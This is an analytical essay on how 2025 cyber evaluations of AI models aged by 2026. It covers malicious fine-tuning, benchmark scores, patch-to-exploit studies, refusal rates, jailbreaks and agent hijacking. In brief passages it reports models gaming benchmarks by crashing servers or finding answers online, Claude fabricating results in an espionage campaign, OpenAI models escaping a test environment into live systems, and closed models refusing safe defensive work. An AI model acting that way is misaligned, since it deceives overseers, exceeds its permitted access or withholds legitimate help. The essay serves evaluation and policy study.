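A careful evaluation result for one fixed model stays true if it states the test conditions. For example, AISI found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on 16-minute tasks, and it specified the token limit, the set-up and the kind of task. Comparisons within one experiment also stay true, such as AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did about equally well on its narrow tasks. Later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra don't change either result.

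The record has to include the model's version. Without a date or version number, a result for "Mythos Preview" could refer to either of the two versions AISI tested.

If a public benchmark's answers leak onto the internet in 2027, they can't have helped a model that finished training in 2026, so the leak doesn't make that model's score wrong. The answers may help later models, though, which would make comparisons between old and new scores less reliable.

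Open-weight models let researchers check such records. Once a developer retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test, but anyone who keeps a copy of GLM-5.2 can run it again years later. If it then scores higher on the same tasks with a new harness, the improvement must come from the harness or other test conditions, because the model hasn't changed.

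## How have the cyber evaluations of 2025 held up?

In December 2026, after two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest cyber range, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget. That advice is reasonable for a company defending its network, but too broad for published evaluations of AI models, because a single report from 2025 can contain both a score that is still correct and a general remark that was wrong within months.

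Four publications from the second half of 2025 contain both kinds of statement: OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Other developers had estimated harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide when anyone can retrain the model. OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, themselves, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

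The researchers assumed an attacker who has technical skill, suitable data and at least a million dollars for computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. To raise its cyber ability, they used reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving the model a terminal, security software and a web browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions.

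Cyber training raised gpt-oss's score only slightly, and within the margin of error, on professional-level challenges that the researchers had kept out of training. No version of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored zero on the five cyber ranges, although four were easy and the researchers expected that a security professional could solve them all.

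Other ways of getting more out of the model, such as training it on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points. The researchers also estimated how far sheer repetition would go, using the formula

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α describes how independent the attempts are. If p is 10 per cent and the attempts are fully independent (α = 1), 12 attempts solve 72 per cent of the challenges. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, they solve only 31 per cent. From gpt-oss's results, the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. They thought a well-funded attacker might manage this when searching open-source code in private, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

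Wallace and colleagues concluded that every model they evaluated had cyber abilities "meaningfully below" the level OpenAI calls High, at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. They judged the added risk from releasing gpt-oss to be small.

That judgement rested partly on a comparison with existing open-weight models, but the researchers made that comparison only for biology. They tested gpt-oss against DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and found that it did not substantially advance the frontier in biology. For cyber, the only other model they tested was o3. CAISI's scores, published later that year, suggest that gpt-oss was well ahead of R1-0528 in cyber, so its release may have raised the cyber ability of open-weight models more than the study implied. Those scores don't cover Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking.

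### Was it really the worst case?

The gpt-oss result is still a valid record of what OpenAI's methods achieved in 2025, but it is less reliable as an upper limit. Wallace and colleagues noted that their training set was small and contained no real undiscovered flaws, and that more elaborate software around the model might have improved its performance.

Security training may do more for other open-weight models. In 2026, Z.ai reported that two months of further post-training had more than doubled its model's score on ExploitBench. The two cases differ in model size, training data and test, so they don't contradict each other.

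One possible explanation for the difference is that gpt-oss mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in this kind of general work, and training on a few hundred security challenges did not fix the remaining weaknesses. GLM-5.2, which has six times as many parameters, may have had fewer of these weaknesses and so gained more from security training.

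The zero scores on the cyber ranges are more clearly out of date. In July 2026, 11 months after the study, UK AISI and CAISI saw the open-weight Kimi K3 complete the 32-step range "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, without the kind of hints OpenAI's models had needed. The ranges are different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a model that can finish such a long attack seems unlikely to fail all four of OpenAI's easy ranges.

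Needing 367 attempts is less of a deterrent now for a different reason, which is that the attempts would cost little. AISI calculated a cost of $0.28 per narrow task for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a stronger model than gpt-oss. At that rate, 367 attempts would cost about $100, although failed attempts at harder tasks would probably cost more. Cost was only part of the deterrent, and the risk of detection on a live network hasn't changed in the same way.

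One of the study's warnings has held up well. Wallace and colleagues wrote that open-weight models could gradually reach dangerous levels over a series of releases without any single release standing out, so developers should also consider a model's absolute risk.

### CAISI's scores from autumn 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. It concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The performance gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

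Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November. In an evaluation published in December, CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI also found it only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and maths, and still behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in cyber and software engineering. The report lists cyber scores for most of the models from both evaluations. Cybench is the set of competition challenges Peters used in his pilot study, and CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities in real web applications.

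| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% |

The phrase "over 20%" understates the cyber gap on these two tests. The best American model led V3.1 by 30 percentage points on CVE-Bench and by 33.5 on Cybench, and solved over 80 per cent more tasks on each.

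CAISI wrote that K2 Thinking improved on the previous open-weight frontier, but in cyber the "modest improvement" appeared on only one of the two tests, CVE-Bench. K2 Thinking scored almost 14 points higher than V3.1 on that test. On Cybench, it scored the same as V3.1 and trailed gpt-oss by 9.5 points, or about four of the benchmark's 40 challenges.

The table also contains the best like-for-like evidence of how quickly a 2025 result could go out of date, because the same organisation used the same tests throughout. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and an update, R1-0528, four months later in May. The update's Cybench score was more than double the original's, so anyone who had assessed R1 in January and assumed the update was much the same would have badly underestimated it.

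### Some of the models had cheated

In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported that CAISI, where they work, had searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. In at least 4.8 per cent of CVE-Bench logs, a model had got credit by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. In at least 0.3 per cent of Cybench logs, a model had found the answer online.

These figures are averages over all the logs CAISI searched, so they can't correct the score of any one model. If CAISI left runs with cheating in its published scores, the ranking would hardly change as long as every model cheated equally. But if K2 Thinking crashed servers more often than V3.1 did, its lead on CVE-Bench would in that case be smaller than it appears. The Cybench scores are less likely to be inflated in this way.

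### What later tests show about DeepSeek and Kimi

Running newer open-weight models on the Cybench and CVE-Bench benchmarks would help check these conclusions, but CAISI's reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no scores on either. By July 2026, CAISI described both as "historical" and was testing new models on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive instead.

The old results still count towards CAISI's combined cyber scale. This lets CAISI compare a model from 2025 with one from 2026 even if they share no test, as long as other models have taken both the old and the new tests.

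DeepSeek was still well behind the best American models in May 2026. The gap on the old tests can be roughly compared with the gap on the new one by using each model's odds of solving a task. In 2025, the best American model's odds were about 3.5 times DeepSeek V3.1's on CVE-Bench and 4.2 times on Cybench. In 2026, GPT-5.5's odds were about 5.2 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's in CAISI's results for CTF-Archive. The 2026 figure depends heavily on the newly released GPT-5.5, since the odds for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, were only 1.8 times V4 Pro's.

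The 2025 scores were much less useful for predicting what open-weight models would soon be able to do. AISI found that V4 Pro, released in April 2026, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest closed models of November 2025. So an open-weight model had probably overtaken GPT-5 and Opus 4 in cyber within seven months of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation and within six months of K2 Thinking's release.

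Results from outside cyber support this, and the comparison is closer to like for like because CAISI used the same software-fixing benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, in 2025 and 2026. Opus 4 had the highest score in the 2025 table, at 67 per cent, and V3.1 scored 55 per cent. In 2026, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent. Changes in CAISI's set-up may account for part of the rise.

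CAISI's conclusion about cost reversed. In September 2025, it found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. In May 2026, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI used different models and fewer benchmarks the second time, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, a reader who relied on the 2025 finding would have been wrong about whether open-weight models make repeated attempts cheaper.

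CAISI's security findings about DeepSeek's models did not carry over to every Chinese open-weight model. In 2025, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work, an attack called agent hijacking. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. In July 2026, none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, though attacks that an automated system had developed for the purpose succeeded sooner against it than against American closed models.

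Published scores don't allow a direct comparison between Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3, which Moonshot released eight months later. K2 Thinking has no published result on "The Last Ones" or ExploitBench, and K3 has none on CAISI's two older tests. K3 is almost certainly better at cyber work, but we can't tell by how much. K2 Thinking's weights are public, so anyone with the hardware could run it on ExploitBench and find out.

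### UK AISI's cyber chapter, a year later

UK AISI published its Trends Report on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report covers models released up to October 2025. AISI said the report was a snapshot and that readers should not treat it as a forecast.

In the cyber chapter, UK AISI reported that the best models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from less than 9 per cent in late 2023. The best models had almost certainly passed that mark by April 2026, when Mythos Preview succeeded in most of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which are two levels harder, although it had a larger token budget. The Trends Report defines "apprentice" inconsistently, as less than a year's experience in one place and one to three years' in another.

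The chapter also contains the statement that went out of date most dramatically, a heading that said models "still struggle" with realistic multi-stage attacks. Under it, AISI presented results for the first three of nine flags in one cyber range. Models increasingly found the easiest flag but rarely found the other two, even though AISI scored each flag separately. The statement held for four months for closed models, until AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones", and for about seven months for open-weight models, until Kimi K3 did the same.

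AISI did not name the range with nine flags or the models it had tested, so outsiders can't tell whether any later result comes from the same environment. Either way, its general conclusion that models struggle with attacks in several stages is out of date, at least on networks without active defenders, because a model has since completed a 32-step attack.

AISI later disclosed that in February 2026, two months after the Trends Report came out, it had revised the doubling time from eight months to 4.7. The new figure is consistent with the chart in the Trends Report, which gives eight months as "an estimated upper bound". But the summary at the front left out that qualification and gave the pace as "roughly every eight months", which is the version most readers will have remembered.

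The chapter's findings about test conditions have held up better. AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's harness, which raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The best version also reached a 25 per cent success rate with about an eighth of the tokens an unoptimised harness needed. AISI concluded that ordinary tests may understate what a model can do, and it gave the same warning about Zero Energy a year later.

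The report estimated a lag of four to eight months for general ability. For cyber, that estimate would have been too short in December 2025, when AISI's then unpublished tests showed a lag of six to ten months, but it was about right by July 2026.

### Which findings still hold?

Nearly everything the testers reported about specific models remains true. But by July 2026, most of the results that readers could have taken as limits on open-weight models, or on AI in general, were out of date.

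| Finding from 2025 | As a result for the models tested | As a general statement | Later test like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues: security training barely improved gpt-oss | Holds for OpenAI's methods | Not true of GLM-5.3 | No: different models, data and tests |
| Wallace and colleagues: no model completed a range without hints | Holds | Overtaken by closed models in April 2026 and by an open-weight one in July | No: different ranges |
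| CAISI: DeepSeek V3.1 was far behind in cyber | Holds | Open-weight models passed the American models of the time by April 2026 | No: CAISI changed its tests |
| CAISI: V3.1 cost more than a comparable American model | Holds | Mostly reversed by May 2026 | Partly: same tester, different models |
| CAISI: Kimi K2 Thinking was behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in cyber | Holds | Overtaken by April 2026 | No: CAISI changed its tests |
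| UK AISI: models struggled with attacks in several stages | Outsiders can't check | Overtaken in April 2026 (closed) and July 2026 (open-weight) | Unknown: AISI did not name the range |
| UK AISI: the best models completed half of apprentice-level tasks | Outsiders can't check | Almost certainly overtaken by April 2026 | Partly: similar tasks, larger budget |

Outside researchers can't fully check some of the results that have held up. OpenAI kept the weights of its maliciously fine-tuned models private, for good reason, and other researchers would need its training software to repeat the work exactly. CAISI used an internal version of CVE-Bench. Cybench is public, but it would now be a poor test of the best models, because Claude Opus 4.5 could already solve most of a subset of it in late 2025, and the published solutions have had more time to get into the training data of later models.

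These four publications show how evaluations go out of date, but not how often. They are prominent reports that can be compared with later results, and they cover leading models in a year of unusually fast progress, so their general statements may have aged faster than most. An evaluation that reported only that a weak model was weak would contain little that could go out of date. Estimating how often findings fail would require collecting every cyber evaluation published in a given year, writing down each claim in advance, and checking all of them after the same number of months.

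## Do test scores show what open-weight models can do in real attacks?

When Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", it started inside the simulated network, had a planted route to the goal and faced no defenders. It would not have that help against a real company's network. But a real attack would also have advantages that the test lacked, such as an experienced person to redirect the model when it got stuck. Test scores can therefore overstate or understate what a model can do in a real attack.

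### Where scores overstate the danger

In March 2026, the NCSC reported that attacks by the AI models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on national access to AI. Even a small risk of detection adds up over a long attack. If a security team had a 5 per cent chance of stopping the attack at each of 32 steps, about 19 per cent of attempts would get through. A model that completes the range in every test would succeed about one time in five, and a model that completes it in 10 per cent of tests would succeed about one time in 50. The 5 per cent is an assumption. Testers can't measure the real figure until their ranges include defenders, and even Zero Energy had no security team.

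An exploit for one piece of software may also give an attacker little control of the computer. ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.3 improved so much, covers flaws in the part of Chrome that runs a website's code. Browsers confine that code to a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the machine. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), an attacker has to combine a flaw in Firefox's sandbox with a separate flaw to take over the browser fully. When Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox early in 2026, Mozilla said that attackers would have needed other flaws as well (Axios, *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Claude wrote an exploit for one of the 22, but it worked only in a test environment (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

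Most software flaws are never used in a known attack. By late October 2026, Microsoft had more than 4,000 recorded vulnerabilities for the year, while the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws had gained only 26 Microsoft entries, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Attackers may have used others without anyone noticing. Still, a model that finds many more flaws won't necessarily cause many more attacks, even though benchmarks such as CyberGym reward it for finding them.

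Attackers mostly rely on known flaws that their victims haven't patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski likewise say that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Such attacks are less of a threat to companies that maintain their systems, but a model doesn't need frontier ability to exploit these weaknesses in companies that don't.

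### Where scores understate it

Most tests leave the model to work alone, but Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, some human help and public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined the flaws into an exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40. In another session, GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's researchers found new flaws in a browser, and the model combined them so that a malicious web page could read files on a visitor's computer. On ExploitBench, where it worked alone, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in only 12 per cent of attempts.

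These are individual successes that a competitor chose to report, so they don't give a success rate. Anthropic's researchers are also experts, and a beginner might not get the same results in 20 minutes, or even in several days.

The lack of defenders matters less in a test of exploit development than in a cyber range. Attackers can build exploits on their own computers, where failed attempts alert nobody, and they can afford many attempts at the prices AISI recorded. Tests of exploit development therefore resemble the real task more closely than tests of moving through a network.

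### Turning Firefox's fixes into attacks

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships the version that contains them. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap. During this gap, an attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix can exploit the flaw against people running the newest released version of Firefox.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which Epoch AI published in October, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. The researchers gave the model a Firefox release, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of that release, and told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. The model then worked without help for up to 48 hours in an offline environment, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Its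 goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Someone with this kind of access could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep a user logged in to a website.

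The six successes aren't independent evidence, because the releases came out within about six weeks and presumably share most of their code. Every attack on the newest releases also relied on the same extra flaw, which nobody had published and which GLM-5.3 rediscovered in each attempt. Ament and colleagues reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, but it isn't known whether GLM-5.3 could also defeat version 159.0.

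The extra flaw also makes the result more worrying, because GLM-5.3 did more than read Mozilla's fixes. When the published flaws were not enough, it found another by itself.

The $1,000 figure doesn't include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including early tests and work on the offline environment. An attacker could skip some of this, but the first attack would still cost more than later ones. The study also didn't test whether an attacker could lure people to the page, avoid detection or use stolen passwords.

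The researchers spent about another $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, which failed. They don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Anthropic's cheap Chrome exploit is consistent with this failure, because that model started with the two flaws already identified.

Closed models had shown a similar skill a few months earlier. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. It also built 8 complete exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Developers therefore can't rely on private source code to hide what a patch fixes. Ament and colleagues haven't tested open-weight models on patches to software with private source code.

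### How long users stay exposed

A simple sum shows why faster exploits matter:

exposed time = wait for release + wait for installation − time to build the exploit.

Suppose a fix is public for 14 days before release, and a user installs the update two days after the release. An expert who needs three weeks to build an exploit is too late to attack that user. An attacker who uses GLM-5.3 and needs the full 48 hours to build one has 14 days to attack. If the fix is released after seven days instead, that attacker has only seven days.

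Shortening the wait at the developer's end does little for devices that update slowly. KIberblick reports that Epoch is particularly concerned about router firmware and smartphone operating systems, whose updates often take weeks or months. If an update takes 90 days to arrive and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, 88 days remain for attacks. If the attacker needed four days instead, 86 would remain.

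Real attackers can already move quickly. Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, as relayed by Digital Today, describes attacks on two software tools, Langflow about 20 hours after its flaw was disclosed and Marimo about ten hours after. Digital Today doesn't link either attack to an AI model, so these cases don't show that AI made attackers faster.

*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) confirms that Firefox has had a faster release cycle since September. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla now ships updates weekly and again keeps certain tests private until the fix is released, because they can reveal how a flaw works. Mozilla had seen signs that GLM-5.3 could exploit some of its fixes. Some delay before a fix is released is unavoidable, since a new version needs several days of testing.

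Mozilla also plans to publish fixes for different layers of Firefox's defences at different times, so an attacker would get clues about only one of the flaws they need. This should make attacks harder, but Epoch's study suggests it won't always prevent them, since GLM-5.3 found the missing flaw without a published fix to guide it.

### How often models refuse

GLM-5.3 didn't refuse Epoch's requests, and no provider's safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's. Ament and colleagues had described the task as a security exercise, but they say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

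Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, measured refusals more systematically in November. Their benchmark has 430 tasks, each built around a known flaw or a security challenge. For each one, the model gets three separate requests, or 1,290 in total:

- find and explain a flaw in the code
- build a demonstration that triggers the flaw
- build an exploit that achieves an attacker's goal, such as reading private data.

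The researchers count every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Demonstrations can be either, since some only crash a program and others are nearly finished attacks. Three security experts scored each demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that would need less work to become an attack. The researchers counted scores of 3 and 4 as risky. This gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

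| Model | Safe requests refused | Risky requests refused | Success on risky requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro (open-weight) | Under 2% | Under 2% | 59 to 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 28% | All | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 62% | All | None |

GLM-5.3 refused no requests, DeepSeek's model refused five, and Xiaomi's MiMo refused ten. The success rates cover only the requests whose results the researchers could check automatically.

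Five of the seven closed models refused every demonstration and every exploit, including 157 demonstrations that the researchers considered safe. The other two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, sometimes helped with risky requests and succeeded on 22 and 41 per cent of them, respectively. Both were poor at telling safe demonstrations from risky ones. Opus 4.8 refused 93 per cent of the safe demonstrations and 76 per cent of the risky ones.

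Some of these mistakes are debatable, because pairs of experts disagreed almost a fifth of the time about whether a demonstration was safe or risky. But this disagreement can't account for the many requests to explain a flaw that Opus 5.5 refused, because the researchers always count such requests as safe.

The provider's filters or a switch to another model, rather than the model itself, caused 99.5 per cent of the closed models' refusals. All ten of MiMo's refusals also came from the company hosting it. Private copies of open-weight models have no such filters, so the table mainly shows the difference between supervised and unsupervised access.

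The success rates overstate how much the open-weight models would help an attacker. The models had the source code and, for the risky requests, a description of the flaw. Also, 135 of the tasks came from Exploit-DB, a public collection of exploits, so an attacker could download a working exploit for those flaws instead. The benchmark shows that open-weight models will attempt these tasks and can often complete them, but not that they would get past a defended network.

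A published demonstration can also help these models considerably. Saebo and colleagues gave DeepSeek and MiMo working demonstrations with the highest risk score and asked for full exploits of the same 27 flaws. DeepSeek's successes rose from 15 to 26, and MiMo's from 21 to 26.

Other testers have reached different conclusions about GLM-5.2. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in its test, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the test, according to The Next Web. The wording of the requests may explain the difference, and an attacker can choose wording that doesn't sound malicious. Anthropic also altered GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals, and found that the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

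Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike Z.ai, xAI and Google can still fix these flaws for every user.

### Attacks on record

The best-documented AI-run attack used a closed model. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and that a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work. The evidence of Claude's involvement is strong because Anthropic runs the model.

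Misuse of open-weight models is harder to establish. Even if investigators find that an attack used open-source AI tools, the model itself may have been closed. In the Claude campaign, for example, the attackers used a closed model with largely open-source tools.

Mozilla's security notice for Firefox 159 lists 167 flaws and doesn't mention attacks using any of them, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. The notice gives no sign that anyone had used Epoch's method against real people by then, though such an attack could easily go unnoticed.

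A lack of confirmed cases would be only weak evidence that open-weight models are harmless. Anthropic could see what the spies asked Claude to do. But when attackers run a model on their own machines, investigators must identify it from the traces the attack leaves on the victim's systems, and different models may leave similar traces.

OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence that ability in tests can carry over to real networks. OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, got out of a test environment, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. A company's ordinary defences therefore won't necessarily stop a model with these abilities. But the models were closed and among OpenAI's most capable, so an open-weight model might not have been able to do the same.

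### Who gains more from open-weight models?

Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach. Closed models had refused some of the defensive work, which fits the pattern that Saebo and colleagues later measured. A model months behind the frontier that did the work was more useful to Hugging Face than a stronger one that refused.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

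Delangue is right that defensive work can spread widely, since a security fix protects every user who installs it. Antipov reports that Mozilla has used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to find flaws in Firefox since February, and has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. But these gains came from closed models. Mozilla believes that early access to them let it find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. It would not have had that head start if everyone had received the models at once.

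Papadatos's argument is strongest for organisations that are slow to install fixes. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities in September, about ten times the normal monthly number, and more than 1,400 in October. Hackaday reports that Microsoft credits AI for the increase. Administrators often have to test each update and take machines out of service to install it. Until they install it, the published fix helps attackers more than it helps the organisation.

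The two men are partly talking about different defenders. A software company with automatic updates can pass the benefit of a better model on to its users within days. A hospital could use an open-weight model to investigate a break-in, as Hugging Face did, but the model wouldn't make it easier to switch off equipment that patients need.

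## How should cyber assessments be dated, renewed and used?

An organisation that takes months to install fixes needs cyber assessments that stay valid for months, but many assessments don't stay valid that long. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). The date of an assessment therefore matters most when the assessment found no dangerous capability.

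### Expiry dates and fixed intervals

A tester can calculate an expiry date from the doubling time and the margin between what models can do and what the attack requires. With a twofold margin and a doubling time of 4.7 months, a finding from mid-February 2026 would expire in early July. Adding the date takes almost no work. But the jump in ability that April could have made the finding invalid three months before it expired. Setting a date also doesn't produce a new assessment, so once the date passes, readers have to choose between the old one and none.

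The date should apply to a single claim, not a whole report, so that accurate scores don't expire along with outdated limits.

Retesting at fixed intervals replaces old results, and the computing is often cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 12 runs of AISI's hardest range come to about $2,000. New tests cost far more; that range, for example, took five months to build. Once the best models have saturated a test, repeating it will keep showing no change, even if the models have improved.

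Testing at fixed intervals also leaves gaps. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month later, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. A tester who examined the best open-weight model on 17 June and again three months later would have missed Kimi K3 and tested GLM-5.3 almost three weeks after its weights became public.

### Retesting when something changes

Well-chosen triggers for retesting can close those gaps. A rule that required a new test for each new base model would have missed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai says has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Testing every modified version would be unworkable, since Z.ai's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, lists 37 quantized versions and three fine-tuned ones. Most of the quantized versions are probably no more capable than the original. Testers could screen new versions with a short private test and run the full evaluation only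 on those that score unexpectedly well.

Results on the same page suggest which changes deserve attention. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 tasks in developing attacks, GLM-5.2 completed 29 in two hours and 39 in six, while GLM-5.3 completed 105 in two hours. Two months of post-training therefore increased the number of completed tasks much more than tripling the time allowed, although a different harness may again explain part of the gain.

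A fall in price may not require a new test. If the original tester recorded the success rate and the number of tokens per attempt, anyone can recalculate the cost per success at the new price. A better harness requires a new test because it changes the success rate.

Triggers fail when nobody outside sees the change. An attacker who privately builds a better harness or retrains an open-weight model has no reason to announce it, so testers can allow for such changes only by adding a safety margin.

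### Margins and forecasts

Regular retesting reduces the margin that each finding needs. The table uses AISI's 4.7-month doubling time. Its third column also allows for a change like the one in the Lyptus study, where a larger token budget multiplied a model's time horizon by 3.4. The last column converts this larger margin into task length for a model with a two-hour horizon.

| Time until the next test | Margin for steady growth | Margin with a larger budget as well | Task length to test |
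|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 5.3 | 11 hours |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 8.2 | 16 hours |
| 12 months | 5.9 | 20 | 40 hours |

AISI's longest narrow task takes an expert about 12 hours, so it could support the three-month finding but not the others. Quarterly tests would cost more to run, but they would not need tasks as long as the other findings require.

A developer can also build in a margin by assuming that its new models will be highly capable. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach "High" cyber capability, the second-highest level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Within nine months, that margin was too small. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not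 rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the highest level, "Critical". On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached that level.

Larger margins also have drawbacks. A developer that treats every model as dangerous will restrict some that aren't, and defenders will lose access to them. If the developer never revises that assumption, people can no longer use the label to identify which models need the most care.

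Testers can make their uncertainty explicit by adding forecasts to their results. For example, a tester could report that no open-weight model completed a cyber range and give a 60 per cent chance that one will within six months. This takes little effort, and others can score the forecast later. One common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a model does complete the range in that time, a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 and a forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.81, where lower is better.

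AISI underestimated progress in its forecasts for Zero Energy. But because AISI made a checkable prediction, readers know how far off it was and can allow for that when they read its next forecast.

### What companies and governments require

Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps the Risk Reports and has a section on external review. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, has been able to request such a review since April.

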